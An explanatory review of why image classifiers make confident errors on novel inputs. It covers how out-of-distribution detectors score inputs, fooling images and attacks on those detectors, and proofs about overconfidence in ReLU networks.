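# Confident errors on novel inputs that uncertainty and novelty detectors miss

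## Confidence, novelty and the errors that detectors miss

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels that people have given to many examples. The trained network outputs a probability with each answer, which users tend to read as confidence. That reading is often reasonable when the input resembles the training examples, but on an unfamiliar input the network may make a confident error, which means it assigns a probability close to one to a wrong answer.

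Engineers guard against such errors with a detector, a rule that computes a score for each input and flags the input as novel when the score crosses a threshold. Common detectors compute this score from the classifier's output or its intermediate values. They need little extra computation, but they have no access to anything in the input that the classifier has dropped. It is still an open question how well they can flag novelty that changes the right answer, and what information from other sources would add. Papers on the subject call familiar inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, "in-distribution" and novel inputs "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

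### From an image to a probability

A photograph reaches the network as a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it into new ones. The next-to-last layer produces a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, the representation, and the individual numbers in it are features. For an input x, write the representation as f(x). The last layer turns f(x) into one score per class, called a logit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, write out the standard form. The logit of class k is

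zₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

where training sets the weights wₖ and the bias bₖ. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always add up to one. The sum covers only the classes on the developers' list and has no term for "none of these". A classifier with only the classes cat and dog must therefore divide the whole probability between them, even when the photograph shows an airplane. The split need not be even. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the airplane may happen to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, and the classifier will then be confident.

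Softmax also discards information, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Logits of 10 and 6 give probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, and so do logits of 2 and −2. The exponential inflates small differences, so a gap of 2 between two logits gives the leading class 88%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network that read handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so the paper still proposed confidence as a detector. A confidence score is misleading on its own but gives some information when compared with the scores of other inputs.

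How well low confidence identifies novel inputs depends on the task. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that classified photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. Real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and species outside those groups, and the classifier would assign each of these to one of the 54. Dietterich's team hoped that it would do so with low confidence, so they tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the rule rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the other items.

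### The white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an error that checking for low confidence would miss. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It could learn to separate them by nose shape, whiskers or eyes, but colour alone also separates them, so nothing in the training penalises using only colour. If the classifier relies on colour, it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

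The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but it is enough to show the four possible outcomes. The grey animals and the percentages below were added to fill the cells where colour gives no clear answer.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Black dog labelled dog, 99% | Grey dog labelled dog, 55% |
| **Wrong** | White dog labelled cat, 99% (unknown unknown) | Grey cat labelled dog, 55% (known unknown) |

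Lakkaraju and colleagues call an error with low confidence a known unknown. A user can handle these by sending every low-confidence prediction to a person, though this also sends the grey dog that the classifier labelled correctly. An error with high confidence is an unknown unknown, which the user can't detect from the model's confidence. (Dietterich uses the phrase more broadly, for any aspect of the world that a system's models leave out.) Active learning asks people to label the inputs on which a model is least confident, so it would keep selecting grey animals and never reach the white dog. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore search among the confident predictions, using a limited number of questions to human labellers.

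If the network computes only colour, its representation f(x) of the white dog is the same list of numbers as its representation of a white cat. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps novel inputs onto representations that familiar inputs also have. The nose and whiskers are visible in the photograph but missing from the representation, and everything the network computes afterwards, including the logits and probabilities, depends only on the representation.

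### Which differences matter

Li and colleagues divide novelty into the usual two kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their labels, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or cartoons replace photographs. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, such as the airplane, for which the cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label. Semantic novelty can be near, like an unseen species given to a bird-species classifier, or far, like a handwritten digit given to a chest X-ray classifier.

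The white dog doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Dog is on the list, and coat colour doesn't change the class, so this is by definition a covariate shift. Yet the network's answer is wrong. The distinction that matters to the user is whether the difference from the training data changes the right answer, and it applies to both kinds of shift. Every white animal in training was a cat and this one is a dog, so the novelty matters here. A scratch on the lens or a snowy lawn may be just as new to the network, but it leaves the right label unchanged.

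Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to cope with mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, and would gain little from a detector that flagged every such change.

Whether a detector should flag an input can depend on the model as well as the input. In the master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers a model trained on the feature pairs (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but never (B, B), and asks whether (B, B) should count as out-of-distribution even if the model performs well on it. The white dog is such a pair, since the training data held white animals and dogs but no white dogs. Flagging it would be a false alarm if the network had learned noses and whiskers, but would prevent an error if the network had learned colour.

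### How researchers grade a detector

Two numbers recur in nearly all the experiments, and both compare the scores of a set of familiar inputs with those of a set of novel ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less informative about any one system in use.

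FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar at a fixed threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose that threshold, which is to set it so that a high share of familiar inputs, say 95%, passes. Choosing it requires no novel data. A lower FPR@95 is better, and a detector that guessed would score 95%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing because the convention counts familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector has missed.

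*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the measure this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. But *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that count novel inputs as positives, so the same abbreviation means the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. These papers cite one another without mentioning the difference, so anyone comparing their figures has to check which definition each one uses.

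### Six scores and the questions they answer

The table lists the main families of detector, and a higher score always means a more novel input. In the formulas, μₖ is the average representation of the training examples in class k, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how representations spread around those averages. u(x) is the representation rescaled to length one, and uₙ is the n-th closest rescaled training representation to u(x). H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread, and pᵐ is the probabilities from the m-th of several networks.

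| Detector | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −maxₖ pₖ | Is there a clear favourite among the known classes? |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ zₖ | How strongly does the input match its best class? |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | How much evidence is there for the known classes together? |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ) | How far is the representation from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread? |
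| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖u(x) − uₙ‖ | How far is the representation from actual training examples? |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(average of pᵐ) − average of H(pᵐ) | Do separately trained networks give different answers? |

Li and colleagues' central criticism is that none of these questions is whether the input comes from a different distribution. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, measures label uncertainty, or doubt about which of the known classes is right. This uncertainty is high for an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog but very low for the white dog. Even so, Li and colleagues counted the method among the most competitive detectors in 2025.

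Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because softmax confidence works poorly with many classes. When many classes look alike, softmax spreads the probability among them, so a familiar image gets low confidence merely because its exact class is hard to pick. The raw logit does not have this problem. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the change raised average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86, but most of the gain came from textures and computer-generated blobs. On 69 kinds of scene that the network had never seen, a nearer and more realistic kind of novelty, FPR@95 was 88% with softmax and 89% with the maximum logit.

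Energy uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain its advantage with an identity:

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ zₖ + energy

For familiar inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low. Softmax confidence adds the two, so they partly cancel. For example, a familiar photograph and a novel image of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR@95 over six sets of novel images from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on textures, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the metric. *TriScore* (2026) still uses energy as one of three signals, after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data, because some classes get larger logits regardless of the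 image.

The two distance scores do not use the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues argue that an input can lie far from the boundary between classes, and so get high confidence, while also lying far from every training example. The Mahalanobis distance tests for this directly. It assumes that the representations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same spread. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption statistically, and the representations they examined did not meet it. Their own score does not rely on the assumption and measures the distance to the n-th nearest training example. They set n to 50 in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On the same network, average FPR@95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely by type of image, and Mahalanobis distance missed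 9% of house numbers but 84% of photographs of places.

Both scores rely on novel inputs being far from familiar ones in the space of representations. This often holds for inputs that are very different from the familiar ones. With a network trained to pull images of the same class close together, Sun and colleagues' method missed only 2.4% of house numbers, but it missed 39% of images from CIFAR-100, a related collection of everyday photographs with different classes. The condition fails completely for the white dog in the colour-only network, because the dog's distance to the white cats is zero.

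To build an ensemble, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of a network, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The copies are meant to agree on inputs similar to the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The score in the table measures this disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and shrinks as the networks see more. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a simpler score, the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities.

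Suppose three of five networks give a 99% probability that the white dog is a cat, and the other two give a 99% probability that it is a dog. The score is then about 0.89 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and the detector flags the image. If all five have learned the colour rule, each gives 99% for cat and the score is zero. This is a real possibility because all five learned from the same photographs.

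### What a missed input costs

Detection matters most for a system that is meant to act by itself on familiar inputs and hold back on others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it hold back by switching to a cautious fallback or deferring to a person. In Dietterich's design, the detector rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold, and the classifier labels the rest. When the detector misses a novel input, the classifier therefore labels it like a familiar one, and the user receives the answer without any deferral. Hendrycks and Gimpel had medical diagnosis in mind, where the result is a wrong diagnosis that no doctor was asked to check.

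If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector with an FPR@95 of 60% will accept about 60 of them when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A rate this high is realistic. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of novel images, and the average FPR@95 exceeded 60% for each of the scores maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy. Their largest network did better, but still accepted between a third and somewhat over half of the novel images, depending on the collection and the score.

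| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The threshold is set to flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495. It also catches 40 of the novel inputs, but misses 60, which the reviewers never see. The reviewers therefore open about 535 cases to find 40 novel ones, or roughly one in thirteen. If novel inputs were ten times rarer, they would open some 500 cases to find four. FPR@95 would still be 60% and AUROC would not change, because neither metric depends on how common novel inputs are.

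A stricter threshold catches more novel inputs but also flags more familiar ones. Dietterich's group trained a detector on images of the letters A and B and tested it on the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. At those rates, the detector would flag about 5,045 of the 10,000 inputs for people to check.

How many of the 60 missed inputs are misclassified depends on the kind of novelty. Under a covariate shift, the classifier may still label many of them correctly, but if they belong to unseen classes, every label is wrong. If the detector uses softmax confidence, it accepted these 60 because the classifier's confidence was high enough for them to pass as familiar inputs, so the user has no reason to check them.

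## Images built to draw confident wrong answers

The white dog is a thought experiment, but researchers can also produce confident errors deliberately. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for "fooling images", which a classifier labels with near certainty although people see nothing recognisable in them. The search targeted two classifiers. LeNet read the handwritten digits of MNIST with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and its first choice was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, a respectable figure for the time.

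### The evolutionary search

The search imitates natural selection. It keeps an archive with one image per class, the one that has drawn the highest probability for that class so far. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the network on the changed image.
4. For every class where the new probability beats the archive's best, store the new image in place of the old one.

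The search uses nothing from the network except these probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like television static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search mutates this formula, which combines simple functions such as sines and bell curves. For example, a bell curve of the horizontal position makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine of the vertical position makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already evolved recognisable pictures with CPPNs by picking the ones they liked. The researchers hoped that their own search would produce recognisable pictures too, but it mostly didn't.

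| Network | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| ImageNet | Real photographs, correctly labelled | – | 86.7% |

Static images reached 99.99% confidence for all ten digit classes in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, they failed for most classes even after 20,000 generations, although they reached 99% or more for 45 of them. CPPN images did much better there, and their median confidence slightly exceeded that of photographs the network had labelled correctly. A confidence threshold that accepted half of those photographs would therefore accept more than half of the CPPN images. A third method, gradient ascent, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the probability of a chosen class. It also reached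 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

### Why a few features are enough

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that the search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, and adding the rest of the object brings no benefit. For example, the "starfish" image contains the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell. They concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects, since a real remote control has a limited number of buttons. The drops were small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

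They also explain this in terms of probability. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but its training does not require it to learn p(x), the probability of the image itself. It divides the space of all possible images among its classes, and the region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the part containing real starfish photographs. The classifier assigns high confidence to an image deep inside that region, however far the image is from any photograph. A theorem establishes a similar result for networks built from ReLU units, a common type. A generative model, which also estimates p(x), might expose such images, but in 2014 these models could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

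The search did worst on dogs and cats, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations without deciding between them. One is that ImageNet includes many breeds, and therefore many training photographs of these animals, so the network may have learned more about them. The other is that softmax may be splitting the probability between similar classes, such as Japanese and Blenheim spaniels. In that case, the low confidence reflects uncertainty between labels and has nothing to do with the image being meaningless.

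### Second networks and retraining

To test whether the images exploited quirks of one particular network, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and ran them through another that differed only in its random starting point. For ImageNet, the second network gave the same label 64% of the time, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases. For digits, the figures were 46% and 27%. Only about a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design.

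A second network is thus a useful check on images made without it, but a search can also be designed to fool both networks. When the researchers evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different designs, they found fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with average confidence of 90% or more within 4,000 generations. That average requires at least 70% confidence from each network, so a detector based on their disagreement would also have had little disagreement to detect.

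Another remedy is to add the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a digit classifier, adding 6,000 fooling images, retraining the network and evolving new images against it. They then repeated the process, adding 1,000 more images each time. The network's median confidence in the new images fell in some rounds, to as low as 72.5%, but always recovered. For the fifteenth network it was 99.15%, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

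The result on ImageNet was different. The researchers added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and after one round of retraining the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Accuracy on real photographs did not fall. They suspect that a network can tell CPPN pictures from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. Consistent with this, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. It had evidently learned the general style of CPPN images. Retraining therefore protected the network against new CPPN images, but the result does not extend to static or other kinds of images, because both the training and the test images came from CPPNs.

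### Detectors and the attacks on them

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tested a detector on these same fooling images. Their method, OpenMax, starts from the full list of 1,000 logits that AlexNet computes for an image. For each class they average these lists over the training images that the network labels correctly. They then fit a statistical curve to the 20 largest distances from that average, which shows how far a genuine member of the class can stray. For a new image, the curve turns the distance from each leading class into a weight ωₖ, which is close to 1 for a typical member and falls as the distance grows. OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and gives what it has taken away to an extra class, "unknown":

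new zₖ = ωₖ zₖ

z(unknown) = Σₖ (1 − ωₖ) zₖ

Softmax then runs over all 1,001 values. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

The test set held 50,000 familiar photographs, 15,000 photographs from unseen classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the total) than softmax confidence with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the plain network. The plain network cannot reject any image, so it gets all 30,000 novel images wrong. OpenMax's net gain over the plain network is about a third of that number, which is progress but far from a solution.

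Fooling images were the easier case for OpenMax. A photo of a real hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, other large fish and whales. The evolutionary search that produced the fooling images didn't have to reproduce that pattern, because it could raise the softmax probability just as well by lowering other logits. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that this reasoning fails for novel inputs that resemble a known class. An unseen species of shark can produce much the same pattern as a known one, so OpenMax may accept it.

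They also expected OpenMax to be hard to evade, because an attacker's image would have to keep the other 999 logits in proportion. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) note in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that later researchers did attack it successfully. Their own attacks targeted a simpler detector, the maximum logit. Dietterich and Guyer, who hold that such scores detect only the absence of familiar features, had predicted that an attacker could very easily raise one logit enough to hide a novel object.

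Enevoldsen and colleagues took a published network that knew 20 classes of small ImageNet photographs and used 180 others as novel classes. Without an attack, the maximum logit separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. They then changed each novel image by the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ maxₖ zₖ)

The attack makes novel images look familiar by moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the largest logit. One such step reduced the AUROC to 0.12. Many smaller steps within the same limit reduced it to 0.01, which almost completely reversed the ranking. The opposite attack, which makes familiar images look novel, was less effective, reducing the AUROC to 0.34 in one step and 0.06 in many.

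The attacker in these experiments knows the network's weights and which images are novel. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the logits of familiar and novel images alike, the ranking stayed largely the same. They tested only one network design on one dataset. An attacker who wants just one novel image accepted would not need to know which other images are novel, because they would change only that image.

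### Changing the image and keeping the logits

In all these attacks, the network's output changes when it shouldn't. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) did the opposite. They changed an image's content, and with it the right answer, without changing the network's output.

Their main tool was an invertible network, one whose final numbers are enough to reconstruct the input exactly. The first 1,000 of those numbers serve as the logits, zₛ. The others, zₙ, play no part in the classification. This network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, about as many as standard networks did. To make an altered image, Jacobsen and colleagues took zₛ from one photograph and zₙ from another and ran the network F backwards:

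x = F⁻¹(zₛ from the first photograph, zₙ from the second)

The result looks like the second photograph but has exactly the logits of the first. Almost any content could be combined with almost any set of logits. Adjusting an image until its logits matched those of a different image produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network, ResNet152.

Softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy and OpenMax all compute their scores from the logits, so each must give the altered image the same score as the original photograph. A detector that uses other parts of the network may do better. The invertible network, for example, preserves the difference between the two images in zₙ.

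Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Write I(y; x) for the information that an image carries about its label. Because the network is invertible, this splits exactly into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

Cross-entropy training increases only the first part. Once a few features predict the labels of the training images, moving more evidence into the logits does not lower the loss. The leftover evidence can be substantial. A second classifier given only zₙ did better than the original.

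They then ran an experiment equivalent to the white-dog example. In one version of MNIST, they added a single pixel to every training digit, and the pixel's position indicated the class. When they removed that pixel at test time, a standard network's error rate rose from zero to 74%. In a second version, background textures indicated the class in training but were random at test time, and the error rate was 88%. The digits were clearly legible in both versions.

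As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from zₙ and trained the main network to make that classifier fail, which forces the evidence into the logits. Compared with ordinary training of the same invertible network, this lowered the error from 57% to 35% for the pixel and from 74% to 60% for the textures. The repair is partial and was tested only on digits. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that training against small perturbations, a standard defence against adversarial attacks, can make networks more vulnerable to changes of content that leave the output unchanged.

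### Models that compare images with text

Many current systems, including the widely used CLIP, have no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the match by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for one image that would match many captions at once by raising its lowest similarity to any of the chosen captions. When the captions were the titles of ten famous paintings, the best image scored about 0.54 with every title, while the real paintings scored around 0.3 with their own.

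A single image outscored 97.9% to 99.9% of the real photographs of 25 ImageNet classes, depending on the search method used to find it. The lowest figure came from a search that needed no access to the model's weights. The same images also beat an average of 74% to 89% of real photographs across the other 975 ImageNet classes, whose captions were not part of the search. Two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

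Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. CLIP's embeddings of images and captions lie in somewhat separate regions, so even a photograph that fits its caption only gets a similarity score of about 0.3, and an image unlike any photograph can score higher. Shifting the two regions towards each other cut the success rate of the existing fooling images to about 1–3%. New images built against the shifted model still scored higher than 39% to 63% of photographs.

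The same group also trained a separate network to recognise fooling images from their pixels, and it was right 99% of the time. Unlike a score computed from CLIP's own numbers, this detector had direct access to the image and tens of thousands of labelled examples. But the same search method produced both those examples and the test images, as in the ImageNet retraining experiment of 2014.

In the newest experiment of this kind, *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start from a white canvas, repeatedly propose a random change to one colour value of one pixel, and keep each change that raises the image's similarity to a target text. With CLIP, they had altered about 0.3% of the canvas's colour values after 50,000 proposals. For 94.1% of ImageNet captions, the canvas matched its intended caption better than any of the other 999. The canvases'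 average similarity to their captions was 0.33, against 0.27 for real photographs. With BiomedCLIP, a medical model, canvases without any anatomy matched radiology reports better than the patients' actual images did (0.51 against 0.41).

The test most relevant to detectors used DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. The search aimed for the average representation of 50 photographs of a class. The median canvas had a similarity of 0.64 to this average, compared with 0.61 for the median real photograph, though the canvases had a lower mean because some searches fell well short. Gupta and colleagues did not run a novelty detector, but one that measured cosine distance from the class average would rate the median canvas as more familiar than a typical photograph of the class. OpenMax had worked because the 2014 search left its images far from the class averages, but a search that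 aims for the average can evidently produce images close to it.

### Errors without a search

Researchers found all of these images by searching for them. The searches prove that such inputs exist, and that they are easy to find when a few thousand generations or a single gradient step is enough. They don't measure how often a camera or a user will supply one by accident. These studies offer little evidence on that question, and it is mixed. When Gupta and colleagues made the same number of changes to the canvas at random, its matches stayed near chance. But Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was highly confident on plain noise, without any search.

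Experiments that degrade or edit ordinary photographs come somewhat closer to everyday use. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested open models that answer questions about images. They replaced an object in each photograph with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was present. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. This novelty matters because the edit changes the right answer, while the rest of the scene presumably still suggested the old one. When the researchers blacked out the object instead, the models still tended to give "yes" a higher probability than "no".

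Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" to the possible answers. When three quarters of the image was black, none of the seven models chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time, though the visible quarter will sometimes have been enough to answer the question. Under heavy noise, two models chose "unknown" in about 80% of cases, a third model in 16%, and the other four almost never. Some models can evidently recognise a useless image, but this also depends on the type of damage.

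Stated confidence can fail in a similar way. In *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), an older version of Claude correctly located a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. Its confidence fell to 70% as blur increased, but at the next blur level it answered Lake Como, Italy, with 75% confidence. GPT-4V, given a photograph with increasing noise, eventually declined to answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

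Stronger models still make mistakes on ordinary-looking images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to answer a question correctly on every one of several tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark does not measure confidence, so it cannot show how many of these errors were unknown unknowns. Its error rates also don't show how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

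## What can be proved about confidence and lost information

A proof can cover a whole family of networks or detectors, while a search that finds a fooling image shows only how one network treats one image. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and real networks meet some assumptions better than others. Researchers have proved results about two separate failures: confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, and a representation can lack the information a detector needs.

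### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The other steps in these networks multiply by fixed weights, add, average or take a maximum. The whole network is therefore piecewise affine, which means it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

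Take an input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. Within one region, the logit of class k is

zₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds the slopes for that class and aₖ is a constant. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The points αx form a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
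2. In that last region, each logit changes at the constant rate vₖ · x. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.
3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Two classes can then tie for the highest rate only in exceptional directions, which is why the result holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

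A one-dimensional example shows how confidence can grow with distance from the training data. Suppose a network has two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and computes the logits x and −x from them. Its training examples lie near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other. Its confidence for a positive x is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which rises from 0.881 at x = 1 to 0.9975 at x = 3 and almost exactly 1 at x = 10, far from any training example.

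Developers often soften overconfident predictions by dividing all logits by a constant, the temperature. This only moves the overconfidence to larger inputs. With a temperature of 10, the network is as confident at x = 100 as it was at x = 10 before the change. The maximum logit and the energy also fail in this example, because x = 10 looks more familiar than any training example by both measures.

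A distance score can succeed here because the logits are weighted sums of the representation, so they can grow without limit only if the representation does too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a proof. In the example, the representation at x = 10 is (10, 0), far from the training examples near (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the Mahalanobis distance would flag it. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues would not, because it first rescales each representation to length one. That turns (10, 0) into (1, 0), which matches a training example.

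### Bounded images and the proposed fixes

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To test how much this matters, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. On each of four datasets, the ordinary network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. With a factor of 8, about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum, so the clipped images are mostly white, but a camera or a faulty file could produce something similar.

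Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances to the training examples xₙ:

zₖ = Σₙ cₖₙ exp(−γ ‖x − xₙ‖²)

Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, the logits become nearly equal, and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove how far x must be from the training examples for every probability to be within a given margin of 1/K. For instance, with ten classes and γ = 1, if the weights cₖₙ of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once x is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training example. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

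They also proposed a training method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of blurred noise images, made either from random pixels or by shuffling the pixels of real images. For each noise image, the method searches nearby images for the one on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to have low confidence on that image. A simpler version, CEDA, omits the search. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

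| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy on familiar images. It brought the network's confidence down to a low level on noise and reduced it substantially on house numbers, but did not change it on CIFAR-100, the novel images most similar to the familiar ones. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks because they also use ReLU units. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9.

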